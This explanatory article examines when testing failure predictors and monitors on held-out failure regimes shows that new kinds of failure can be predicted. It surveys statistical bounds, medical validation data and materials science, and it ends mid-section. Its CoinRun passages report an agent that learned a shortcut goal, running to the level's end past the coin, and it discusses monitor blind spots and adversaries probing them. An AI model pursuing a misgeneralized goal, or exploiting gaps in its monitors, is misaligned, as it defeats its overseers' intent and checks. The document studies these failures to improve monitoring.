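# Testing on held-out failure regimes: when does it show that new kinds of failure can be predicted?

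## What does it mean to predict a failure of a new kind?

A failure predictor is a program that monitors another system and scores how likely that system is to fail. Engineers build them for robots, operating systems and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most predictors learn from records of past runs, some of which ended in failure, but the failures that worry engineers most are often ones that have never happened before. Researchers therefore leave one kind of failure out of the training data, train the predictor on the rest, and test it on the kind they left out. When it does well, they often take the result as evidence that it will catch failures nobody has seen. "Predicting new failures" can mean several quite different things, and whether the test supports that conclusion depends on which one is meant.

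### Episodes, regimes and scores

An episode is one complete run of a system with a recorded outcome, such as a conversation or a robot's attempt to pick up a cup. For a courier firm, each delivery is an episode, and it fails if the parcel does not arrive whole and on time. A failure mode is a recognisable way of going wrong, like leaving the parcel at the wrong house or getting stuck on a hill. A failure regime is a set of episodes that share conditions and a failure mode, and so resemble each other more than they resemble other episodes. Examples include deliveries in snow when vans get stuck on hills, and deliveries in the Christmas rush when drivers mix up addresses. Successful deliveries in the same snow matter too, because a useful predictor has to distinguish the vans that will get stuck from those that will get through.

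In the courier firm, the predictor might be a dispatcher who watches the vans on a map and scores each delivery by how much trouble it is in. A predictor like this, which works during the episode, is called a monitor. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, built monitors for a drone flying among obstacles and a robot arm grasping objects, and their scoring rules are typical. A failure counts as predicted only if the alarm goes off before it happens. An alarm at any point in an episode that ends well is a false alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of successful episodes that set off an alarm. If 1,000 deliveries go well and the dispatcher raises the alarm on 30 of them, the rate is 3%.

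That rate depends on the dispatcher's threshold, the score above which they phone the driver. A low threshold will miss few failures but lead to many unnecessary calls. To compare predictors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random failure gets a higher score than a random non-failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, it can be excellent within the snow regime even if every delivery in snow, good or bad, scores higher than any delivery in summer. A threshold set on summer deliveries would then flag every van in snow.

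The firm can test the dispatcher in two ways. In an in-distribution test, the firm trains on deliveries from March and tests on deliveries from April, on the same streets and in similar weather. In a held-out-regime test, the firm removes every snow delivery from the training files and tests on snow deliveries.

### The CoinRun case

An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. The player's character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. A program generated the levels, which varied too much for the agent to succeed by memorising a few routes.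 The coin was always at the far right end, and the agent reached it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still coped with the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, picking the coin up only when it happened to run into it. A later version of the paper was retitled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and "goal misgeneralization" is now the usual term for cases where an agent's skills carry over to new conditions but its goal turns out to differ from the intended one.

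CoinRun tests an agent rather than a failure predictor, but the same logic applies. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so an agent could succeed by learning to reach either the coin or the right-hand end. The right-hand end was a shortcut, a feature that goes with success in the training data but not in general. More levels of the same design could not have shown which goal the agent had learned, so for this purpose the 100,000 levels count as one regime.

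In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. Their standard agent got the coin 59.13% of the time. A crude program that cycled between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it 55.50% of the time, since a coin often lies on the way. The researchers attributed the difference of 3.63 percentage points to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they watched it jump endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. A score on a held-out regime should therefore be compared with what a trivial rule would score there.

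Koch and colleagues also made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values just before the wall. So the critic had learned the shortcut "get to the wall", while the component that chooses actions had learned "move right". Testing on ordinary levels could not have distinguished these shortcuts from each other or from the real goal.

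The agent ran past the coin less often as the researchers randomized the coin's position in more of the training levels (2, 3, 6 and then 11%). Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

### Four claims of rising strength

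Someone who reports that a predictor "generalises" may mean any of the following:

1. It works on new episodes of the regimes in its training data.
2. It works on one particular new regime, which one can name.
3. It works on most regimes of the sort from which the tested ones came.
4. It works on any new failure whatever.

The in-distribution test bears on the claim about known regimes, and there the theory is in good shape. Farid and colleagues prove a bound of this form, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

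error in new environments ≤ error in training + √[(D + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

Here N is the number of training environments, each supplying one episode, and D measures how far training moved the predictor from its starting point. Suppose D is zero, its best possible value, and δ is 0.01. The added term is then about 0.14 with 200 environments and about 0.016 with 20,000. However, the proof requires that the new environments come from the same distribution as the old ones, so a "novel" environment in this sense is a fresh arrangement of obstacles from the same source. The same restriction applies to a more recent monitor for robots that act on camera images and verbal instructions. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) holds out 10% of the episodes from familiar tasks, along with whole unfamiliar tasks. It gives guarantees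 only for the familiar tasks and reports a measured score for the unfamiliar ones.

A held-out-regime test gives direct evidence about one named new regime. If the firm wants to know how the dispatcher will do in snow, it should test in snow. But the result may not hold for other new regimes. In another experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem placed at random in a maze. When they then offered it a choice between a red gem and a yellow star, it almost always chose the star. A tester who had varied only the gem's position would not have found this problem.

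To say something about most regimes, one needs several of them and an assumption about where they come from. The usual procedure is to train on all regimes but one, test on that one, and repeat until each has had its turn. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, who studied the problem for image classifiers, point out that this kind of cross-validation treats the training and test domains as draws from a "meta-distribution", a larger pool of possible domains. The future regime must come from that pool too. In statistical language the regimes must be exchangeable: nothing known in advance marks one of them, including the future one, as different from the rest. Even then the scores can scatter widely. On a benchmark made of four collections of photographs, the standard training method of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz classified 97.6% of images correctly when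 one collection was the held-out one and 63.3% when another was. Someone who had tested on a single collection could have reported either number. (How much one regime can show is a statistical question in its own right, as is whether a held-out regime is new in more than name.)

No test shows that a predictor can predict every new kind of failure, and probably no real predictor can, because each works from a limited set of signals. A failure that leaves those signals as they are in a healthy run gets the same score as a healthy run. A dispatcher watching vans on a map, for example, cannot know that a parcel left the depot empty. *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability* (Dória and Campos, 2026) gives a milder example from the Linux operating system, monitored through 371 measurements taken every second. Failures rooted in the processor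 became reliably visible a median of 215 seconds before the system failed, but memory failures looked like normal operation until about 41 seconds before. No learning method could have given two minutes' warning of every failure from those signals.

### Flagging, naming and estimating

In all four claims, predicting a new failure means flagging trouble in an episode. It can also mean naming a kind of failure before it has occurred, or estimating how often it will occur.

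Flagging requires only a warning that something is wrong, and even here "prediction" is a loose word. Some monitors warn in advance, while others, like the Sentinel system in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), only detect a robot's failures as they occur. Sentinel uses one detector for erratic movement and another for steady actions that do not advance the task, and the paper acknowledges that these two categories may not cover every failure.

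The Linux study shows how easily predicting a failure can be confused with identifying its kind. Dória and Campos trained a monitor on a processor-heavy workload and tested it on a disk-heavy one and a memory-heavy one. They first reset its alarm thresholds using healthy runs from each new workload. The monitor raised the alarm before 41 of 45 failures on the disk-heavy workload and 47 of 50 on the memory-heavy one, with false alarm rates of about 0.9%, but it identified the failure mode correctly in only 34% and 47% of the failures it caught. These tests used new workloads but familiar failure modes. When Dória and Campos left a failure mode out of training, they tested only the diagnosis, which was right in 0 of 42 cases. They read this as a sign that the modes follow distinct pathways, but a classifier can answer only with labels it has learned, so it could not have identified the missing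 mode. The study doesn't show whether the alarm would have gone off for an unfamiliar failure mode. It might well have, since it responds to departures from healthy behaviour. But it might also go off when no failure is coming, because, as Farid and colleagues remark of anomaly detectors in general, an environment can be extremely unlikely and still benign.

Naming a failure in advance is a different achievement. It means writing down in August that vans will get stuck on the hills in January. An AUROC does not measure this, and a good estimate of frequency does not imply it, because a forecaster could get the frequency of every listed behaviour right and still miss one that was not on the list. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) replays past conversations using an unreleased model, and scores naming behaviours separately from estimating their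 frequency. It uses "taxonomy coverage" for whether audits after release found any important misbehaviour missing from the original list, and "rate calibration" for how close the predicted frequencies came to the observed ones.

Estimating how often a failure will occur starts from a behaviour that somebody has already described. Tests can miss a rare behaviour because they use far fewer queries than users will send. If each query to a chatbot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of showing the problem, while a million queries from users will almost certainly produce it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure, for every test query, the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour, even when no sampled answer does. They take the ten queries with the highest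 probabilities, fit a line to how these highest probabilities grow with the number of queries, and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so it forecasts a known behaviour over a larger number of similar queries.

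### A running example

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose an engineer trains a monitor for a warehouse robot on 20,000 episodes from eleven failure regimes, such as dropped boxes and jammed conveyors. She then tests it on 1,000 episodes from a twelfth regime, crushed soft packages. The robot fails in half of these episodes and succeeds in the other half under the same conditions. The monitor reaches an AUROC of 0.93.

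The 500 failures and 500 successes make 250,000 possible pairs of one failure and one success, and in 232,500 of them the failure has the higher score (counting a tie as half). The engineer still has to choose a score threshold for raising an alarm. One threshold compatible with an AUROC of 0.93 would catch 400 of the 500 failures and raise 50 false alarms, a false alarm rate of 10%. Crushed packages will be much rarer in the warehouse than in her test. If they occur in 1% of 100,000 episodes, the same threshold catches 800 of the 1,000 failures and raises 9,900 false alarms, so about one alarm in thirteen is correct. The AUROC is the same in both settings because it does not depend on how common failures are.

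Her result concerns flagging failures. She, not the monitor, named crushed packages in advance when she chose what to hold out, and because she made half the test episodes failures, the test set cannot show how often crushed packages will occur. A score of 0.93 on 1,000 episodes is strong evidence that the monitor can rank episodes of this twelfth regime. It is weaker evidence about a thirteenth regime that nobody has yet described, because all 1,000 episodes come from a single held-out regime.

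## How much can success on one held-out regime show?

The engineer's 1,000 test episodes are effectively a sample of one as evidence about a thirteenth regime, because they all share whatever made crushed packages easy or hard to spot. A simple statistical model separates the uncertainty about crushed packages from the uncertainty about other regimes.

### A two-level model

Suppose the monitor has a true AUROC on every regime, meaning the score it would get there with unlimited test episodes. The score that a tester observes on one regime is then

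observed score = overall mean + regime effect + sampling error

The overall mean is the monitor's average true AUROC over the pool of regimes. The regime effect is how much easier or harder this regime is than average. Its standard deviation over the pool is the between-regime variation, usually written τ (tau). Sampling error arises because the tester has only a limited number of episodes.

With 500 failures, 500 successes and an AUROC of 0.93, a standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.008. The 95% confidence interval for the monitor's true AUROC on crushed packages is therefore about 0.91 to 0.95. But this true AUROC is the sum of the monitor's mean across regimes and the effect of this particular regime, and the test cannot separate them. A monitor that averages 0.93 would produce this result on a typical regime, and so would a monitor that averages 0.75 on a regime where its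 AUROC happens to be 0.18 above its average.

A forecast for the thirteenth regime has to allow for two regime effects, since crushed packages may have been unusually easy and the next regime may be unusually hard. If the engineer somehow knew that τ was 0.10, the gap between her observed score and the next regime's true AUROC would have a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.10² + 0.008²), or about 0.14. The next regime could then lie anywhere from about 0.65 to 1. The range depends almost entirely on τ:

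| Between-regime standard deviation (τ) | 95% range for the next regime's true AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.87 to 0.99 |
| 0.055 | 0.78 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 to 1 |

These ranges assume that regime effects follow a bell curve, which is a rough approximation so close to the maximum of 1.

More test episodes reduce only the sampling error. If the engineer tested on 100,000 crushed-package episodes instead of 1,000, she would know the AUROC for that regime to within about 0.002. With τ at 0.10, the lower end of the range for the next regime would move only from 0.652 to 0.653. More training episodes reduce neither the sampling error nor the uncertainty about the regime effect. They may produce a better monitor, with a higher mean or a smaller τ, but she would have to test that monitor too, and a test on one regime would leave its regime effect just as unknown. The 20,000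 training episodes in her report therefore don't make the forecast for regime thirteen more precise.

The engineer does not know τ and cannot estimate it from one held-out regime, because it takes at least two scores to see how much scores differ. Medicine has the best data on what happens when people ignore this, because doctors often test the same prediction model in one group of patients after another. *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,603 such tests of 469 models that predict outcomes in heart disease. Just over half of the models had only one test in a new population. With only one test, the usual statistical methods set τ to zero, so the range they give for the next population reflects sampling error alone. The next study's result fell outside such ranges far more often than the intended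 5% of the time.

One example is CRUSADE, a score for heart patients' risk of major bleeding. Its first test in new patients gave an AUROC of 0.82, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 0.87. Eight more tests brought the average down to 0.69, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.76, entirely below the first interval.

The choice of test set can decide the verdict even when every candidate is large. De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation*, had records of 11,931 patients with a burst aneurysm in the brain, from 14 studies, and a model that predicts whether a patient will recover well. They held out each study in turn and read each result as if it were the only one. The AUROC ranged from 0.52, which is hardly better than a coin flip, to 0.84. The three largest studies gave these results:

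| Patients in the held-out study | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3,552 | 0.76 | 0.74 to 0.78 |
| 2,143 | 0.68 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.86 |

No two of these intervals overlap. Each is a sound statement about one study and a poor forecast for the other two.

Regime effects do not always mean that the predictor has broken down. Van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that the AUROC also depends on how much the cases differ from each other. A model that makes perfect use of six measurements will score exactly 0.5 among patients who are identical on all six. In an earlier analysis of 158 tests, members of the same group found that the typical AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data, and that a narrower range of patients accounted for about half of the fall. Large differences between cases can also raise a predictor's score. If every crushed package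 in the engineer's test was completely flat and every good one was pristine, many mediocre monitors would have scored well.

A tester with only one held-out regime can use an estimate of τ from other studies. Across the heart models, τ averaged about 0.055. When van Leeuwen and colleagues used that figure for every model, their ranges contained the next result nearly as often as they should, even after a single test. The same figure would give the warehouse monitor the range from 0.78 to 1 in the table. But the heart models predict the same sort of outcome in new patients, while the engineer wants to know about a new kind of failure. That seems a bigger change, so her τ may well be larger. She could estimate it by leaving out each of her eleven training regimes in turn, retraining the monitor on the rest, and testing it on the one left out.

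### Counting passes and ranks

Testers can avoid assuming that scores follow a bell curve by counting passes. They fix a pass mark before the test, say an AUROC of 0.80, and ask what share p of all regimes the monitor would pass. If the held-out regimes are independent draws from the pool, the chance of passing all k of them is pᵏ. If the monitor does pass them all, the 95% lower bound on p is 0.05^(1/k), because with any lower pass rate, k straight passes would have been less than 5% likely.

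| Held-out regimes, all passed | 95% lower bound on the pass rate | Chance that the next regime scores below all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 in 2 |
| 5 | 55% | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 74% | 1 in 11 |
| 59 | 95% | 1 in 60 |

One pass therefore cannot rule out that a monitor fails on 19 regimes out of 20. This bound is a worst case, but someone who starts out regarding every pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely should, after one pass, put the chance of passing the next regime at two thirds, a modest rise from one half before the test.

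The count also depends on a sensible pass mark. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) object to the habit of calling a medical model "validated" when its AUROC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8. They see no scientific basis for this criterion, and they call a single test in one place and period "only a snapshot".

The last column of the table comes from an argument about ranks. Suppose that the k regimes already tested and the next one are exchangeable, and that none of them was used in training. Ignoring ties, each of the k + 1 regimes is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance that the next one does is 1/(k + 1). This holds whatever the shape of the distribution and however many episodes each regime contains. With one tested regime the chance is one half, so before the test the engineer could have said that the thirteenth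 regime was as likely to score below the twelfth as above it.

After the test, she can compare 0.93 with the scores of similar monitors. If it is unusually high, luck probably contributed to it, and the next score is more likely to be lower. The heart models, for example, averaged about 0.73. Combining that average with the 0.82 from CRUSADE's first test gives a forecast of about 0.78 for the next population. That forecast was still too high, but it was closer to the eventual average than 0.82 was.

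The two methods support different claims. After 19 regimes, there is a 95% chance that the next one will not score below the worst so far, since the chance that it will is 1/(19 + 1), or 5%. It takes 59 passes to be 95% confident that the monitor would pass at least 95% of all regimes, because that claim covers the entire pool.

### What learning theory adds

Statisticians have built on the rank argument to make predictions with guarantees for new groups, mainly through conformal prediction. This method puts a range around each prediction, wide enough to contain the true value with a chosen probability. It is "distribution-free", meaning that it makes no assumption about the shape of the data. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) extends it to data that come in groups, such as repeated measurements on each of several patients.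 The paper's simplest method picks one observation at random from each group and uses the ranks of those observations. At the 95% level, it needs at least 39 groups to give a range with both a lower and an upper limit, however many observations each group has.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, prove a similar theorem for a method that uses all the observations. In their example, researchers have the test scores of children in several classrooms and want a range for a child in a classroom they have not visited. The method has four steps:

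1. Train a predictor on some of the classrooms.
2. Measure its error for every child in the remaining classrooms, which serve for calibration. Call their number K.
3. Give each calibration classroom a weight of 1/(K + 1), shared equally among its children. Put the remaining 1/(K + 1) on an infinitely large error, to stand for the unseen classroom.
4. Find the error that is large enough to cover 95% of the total weight, and extend the range that far on either side of the prediction.

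The range then contains the new child's score with at least 95% probability. The theorem requires the classrooms, including the new one, to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The children within each classroom must be exchangeable too. The guarantee holds however bad the predictor is, because a bad predictor gets a wide range.

With one calibration classroom, half of the weight is on the infinite error, so any guarantee above 50% requires an infinitely wide range, which is correct but useless. A finite range at the 95% level needs at least 19 calibration classrooms. The engineer likewise has only one calibration regime, her twelfth, and adding episodes to it only divides the other half of the weight into smaller pieces.

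Even with enough groups, this guarantee is an average over groups. It allows a predictor to be right about every child in 19 classrooms and wrong about every child in the twentieth. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger guarantee for a whole new group, which it calls an environment. With probability at least 1 − δ, the predicted ranges cover at least a share 1 − α of the examples in the new group. The method leaves each known group out of training in turn and finds how large an error the range must allow to cover a share 1 − α of that group's examples. It then sets the width using a high-ranking value among those errors. For a δ of 5%, this again requires at least 19 groups. The paper also shows that no method can promise full coverage for each particular group without further assumptions. More recent work, such as *Generalized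 Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026), allows for settings where a little data from the new group is already available, but it still treats the groups as exchangeable draws from a common population.

Another line of theory concerns how many regimes, or "domains", are needed to learn how a predictor's error varies among them. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, estimate the level that a predictor's error stays below in, say, 90% of domains. Their theorem allows for two inaccuracies in this estimate. The estimated level may be slightly off, but this inaccuracy vanishes as the number of samples in each domain grows. The level may also hold for fewer than 90% of domains, and this inaccuracy vanishes only as the number of domains grows. In one of their experiments, classifiers identified animals in photographs from automatic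 cameras, with 243 cameras for training and 48 new ones for testing. For a classifier trained in the standard way, the loss (a measure of error) was 0.76 on the median new camera and 5.25 on the worst, and testing on more photographs from the median camera would not have revealed the higher loss.

Estimating a predictor's pass rate can require many regimes. If nobody changes the predictor after seeing the test results, Hoeffding's inequality implies that 185 randomly chosen regimes are enough to estimate the pass rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Estimating it to within 5 points takes 738, because halving the error takes four times as many regimes. This scaling also holds when the guarantee must cover whichever predictor training selects, but the number of regimes then also grows with the complexity of the predictors under consideration. *Set Valued Predictions For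 Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) proves this for classifiers that may answer with several labels at once.

They also prove that if domains may differ in any way, no number of training domains is enough for such a guarantee, even for simple linear classifiers with two or more input features. A finite number is enough under some restrictions on the domains, for instance if the examples of each class form a bell-shaped cloud that differs between domains only in position and size. The theory therefore gives no guarantee to someone who cannot say anything about how future failures may differ from past ones.

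Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, shows that as the number of training domains rises, the number of samples needed in each one falls, but only down to a fixed minimum. Zheng does not assume that the new domains come from the same pool as the old ones, so the bound on the error in new domains contains an extra term for the distance between the old domains and the new. Nobody can calculate this term during training, and no amount of training data removes it. For a failure of an unknown kind, it may well be the largest term in the bound.

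### One severe test

All these calculations treat the held-out regime as a random draw. A critic can fairly object that good experimenters deliberately choose cases on which rival explanations disagree, and that a single result can then be strong evidence. In CoinRun, for example, moving the coin separated two goals that looked the same on ordinary levels. If the agent had reliably fetched the moved coin, we could have rejected the idea that it was merely running to the end without testing 58 more level designs.

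We can use Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of evidence, to see how strong this reply is. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 0.2 probability that her monitor has learned the mechanism behind the failures, such as the robot gripping a package too hard, and a 0.8 probability that it has learned a shortcut. For example, failed episodes may last longer because the robot keeps retrying, and the monitor may only be responding to their length. Suppose also that a monitor that has learned the mechanism has a 0.95 probability of passing the test on crushed packages. How much a pass should change the engineer's estimate of 0.2 then depends on how likely a monitor that has learned a shortcut is to pass too.

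If a shortcut would pass half the time, the probability that the monitor has learned the mechanism rises to

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.32

If a shortcut would pass only 5% of the time, it rises to

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.83

The mild and severe tests could have the same number of episodes and yield the same AUROC, but a pass on the severe test makes it more likely that the monitor will also pass on the thirteenth regime. If shortcuts pass on that regime only 5% of the time, the monitor's chance of passing there is about 34% after a pass on the mild test and about 79% after a pass on the severe test.

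This is consistent with the two-level model. τ cannot be estimated from a single score alone, but the engineer has added a theory that a monitor that has learned the mechanism does well on nearly all regimes, while one that relies on a shortcut does well on some and badly on others. Given that theory, one well-chosen result is evidence about τ. The conclusion then depends on the theory and on the starting probability. A sceptic who starts at 0.05 instead of 0.2 ends at 0.50 after the severe test.

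The strength of the evidence from one success also depends on knowing that the test was severe. Sometimes the designers can guarantee this because they planted the shortcut themselves. In ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits that Eastwood and colleagues used, the task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). Red digits belong to the low group 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. The shape of a digit gives the right answer 75% of the time in all three domains. A classifier that relied on colour alone would get about 10% right on the test. A classifier trained in the standard way scored 27.9%, while one trained on grey digits, which had no colours to learn from, scored 72.1%. A score above 70% is strong evidence that a classifier has not relied on colour, but it gives no evidence about whether the classifier relies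 on a shortcut that works equally well in all three domains.

The engineer did not plant her monitor's shortcuts, so she has to guess what they might be, but she can check each guess. If ranking the test episodes by duration alone gives an AUROC of 0.90, the test was mild, and her monitor's 0.93 is weak evidence that it has learned anything about grip force. If duration alone gives 0.50, she has ruled out that shortcut. The crude program that Armstrong and colleagues ran on CoinRun served a similar purpose by showing how often an agent gets the coin without looking for it. Such checks can prove that a test is mild but not that it is severe, because the monitor may be using a shortcut nobody has thought of. This risk is greatest when the held-out regime resembles the training regimes, because a shortcut that worked in training will probably work again.

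Even a small doubt about the test's severity makes a pass much weaker evidence. Suppose the engineer is 90% sure that a shortcut would pass her test only 5% of the time, but allows a 10% chance that it would pass half the time. On average a shortcut then passes 9.5% of the time, and the probability that a monitor that passed has learned the mechanism is 0.71 instead of 0.83. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, it is 0.46. A failure would be much easier to interpret, because the probability would drop to between 0.01 and 0.02 under any of these assumptions.

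### Do future failures come from a fixed population?

The pass count, the rank argument and the guarantees for new groups all apply only if the future regime comes from the same pool as the tested ones. Researchers can arrange this in some fields. Eastwood and colleagues suggest choosing 100 American hospitals at random, training a system on their data and then deploying it in all American hospitals. The pool is a list of existing hospitals, and random choice ensures that the 100 represent it. The researchers concede that the assumption of independent draws from one pool is "rarely true in practice", since hospitals share funders and suppliers, and that a newly built hospital could invalidate the calculation.

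Nobody can draw up such a list for failures that have not happened yet. The engineer's twelve regimes are the ones that someone noticed, named and recorded hundreds of times, so they are probably more common and more conspicuous than the failures still to come. Exchangeability rules out that kind of difference. Engineers also repair the failures they know about, which leaves the ones they have overlooked. The robot will change too, as it gets new grippers and new software. An opponent who causes failures, such as someone writing malicious prompts for a chatbot, will look for whatever the monitor misses. In most of these cases the next regime is likely to be harder than a random draw from the old ones, so the one-in-two chance of a lower score is probably too optimistic.

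Statistical methods can cope with some kinds of change. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès, Ramdas and colleagues (2022) note that deployed models often violate exchangeability, for example because the data drift over time. They give recent observations more weight and prove that their prediction ranges then lose less reliability under drift. They demonstrate the method on electricity and election forecasts. Weighting recent data helps when next month resembles last month more than it resembles last year. It helps much less with a failure mode that appears for the first time, because even the most recent data contain no example of it.

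The severe-test argument does not depend on a fixed population. If the monitor has learned how excessive grip force damages packages, it should recognise that damage in any warehouse or year. But the argument holds only if the next failure works through the same mechanism. A monitor that has learned everything about grip force will still miss a robot that gently puts an undamaged box on the wrong shelf.

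## When is a held-out regime really new?

A held-out regime can have a new name and still closely resemble the training episodes. Suppose that one of the engineer's eleven training regimes was dented cardboard boxes. If grip force climbs in the same way before a box dents and before a soft package is crushed, then the twelfth regime is mostly a repetition for a monitor that reads grip force. The monitor's AUROC of 0.93 would show success at interpolation, which is predicting for cases between or close to the training cases. Extrapolation is predicting for cases outside the region that the training data cover. The difference is easy to see with one measurement. If the training packages weighed from 1 to 10 kg, predicting for a 6 kg package is interpolation, even if none weighed exactly 6 kg, and predicting for a 30 kg package is extrapolation. With hundreds of measurements, it is hard to tell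 where the covered region ends, and experts often guess wrong.

### Compounds with a missing element

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) checked such guesses on a large scale in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. They trained models to predict the formation energy of crystals, which is the energy absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements. For each task, they held out all compounds containing a given element, all compounds containing any element from a given row or column of the periodic table, or all crystals with a given type of symmetry. They created over 700 such tasks from three databases, the largest with about a million entries. The models included boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees; a neural network called ALIGNN, which represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds; and a language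 model that uses a written description of the crystal.

The main score was R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from always guessing the average of the test compounds. A perfect model scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. On one of the databases, the Materials Project, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for 85% of the held-out elements, and boosted trees did so for 68%. On an ordinary random split, ALIGNN scored 0.996 and boosted trees scored 0.979. Held-out symmetries were easier still, and ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on all of the finest symmetry classes. Li and colleagues point out that slightly distorting a cubic crystal moves it into another symmetry class but leaves its structure almost unchanged.

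The worst results came from hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. For hydrogen and fluorine, R² was negative. ALIGNN's estimates for hydrogen and oxygen compounds were systematically too high but still correlated with the true values (0.7 and 0.9). A measure of ranking alone, such as the AUROC used for failure predictors, would have made these results look much better.

To find out why some elements were so much harder than others, the researchers looked at where the test compounds lay in relation to the training data:

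1. They took the list of numbers by which a model represents each compound. ALIGNN learns these numbers in training, while the trees receive them as input.
2. They compressed the lists to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbours together.
3. They estimated how densely the training compounds lie around each test compound.
4. They counted a test compound as covered if this density exceeded a fixed threshold.

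| Held-out compounds | Share covered by the training data |
|---|---|
| Those with any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Those with five or more elements | 92% |
| Those with magnesium | 76% |
| Those with oxygen | 13% |
| Those with hydrogen | 13% |

These examples come from different databases and models, but the contrast is large. Merchant and colleagues described success on compounds of five or more elements as an emergent ability of large models, but Li and colleagues argue that it was interpolation. A single regime can also contain both easy and hard cases. R² was above 0.9 for the few oxygen compounds that the training data covered and close to 0 for the rest.

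More training data reduced error on the covered regimes and often increased it on the others. ALIGNN's error on compounds of five or more elements fell steadily as the training set grew, but its error on fluorine compounds rose as the set went from 100 compounds to 100,000. In the largest database, going from 10,000 to a million training compounds made the average error on hydrogen compounds five times as large. The errors centred on zero with little data and shifted towards overestimates with more, probably because the model learned the chemistry of the other elements more exactly and hydrogen does not follow it. The error on familiar elements kept falling, so an in-distribution test would have shown only improvement.

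Compounds of a held-out element can be easy to predict because the element's chemical relatives are still in the training data. Xiao and Tadano (2026), in *Materials representations organize transferable supervision for chemical extrapolation*, tested this by removing the relatives too. For each element, they measured the direction in which a pretrained crystal neural network's representation of a compound moves as the element's share rises, and they counted elements with similar directions as close relatives. Copper's six closest were silver, gold, nickel, mercury, cadmium and palladium. They then held out each element in turn, along with all compounds of its six closest relatives, while keeping the training set at 10,000 compounds. On the largest database, the average error in formation energy rose by 0.10 to 0.11 electronvolts per atom, which is more than the total error of boosted trees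 in Li and colleagues' random split. When they instead removed the elements ranked 11th to 16th in similarity, the error changed by less than 0.005 electronvolts per atom.

They also found that the difficulty depends on how much of the held-out element a compound contains. When the share was low, most models did nearly as well as on familiar chemistry. A test set of compounds containing magnesium therefore mixes almost ordinary compounds with very unusual ones, and the average score depends on the proportions.

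### Storms missing everywhere or in one ocean

Cases can be new in kind or in degree. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) tests these separately. One test holds out unfamiliar structures with energies inside the training range, and another holds out familiar structures with energies outside it. Similarly, a storm can be new to an ocean or stronger than any on record.

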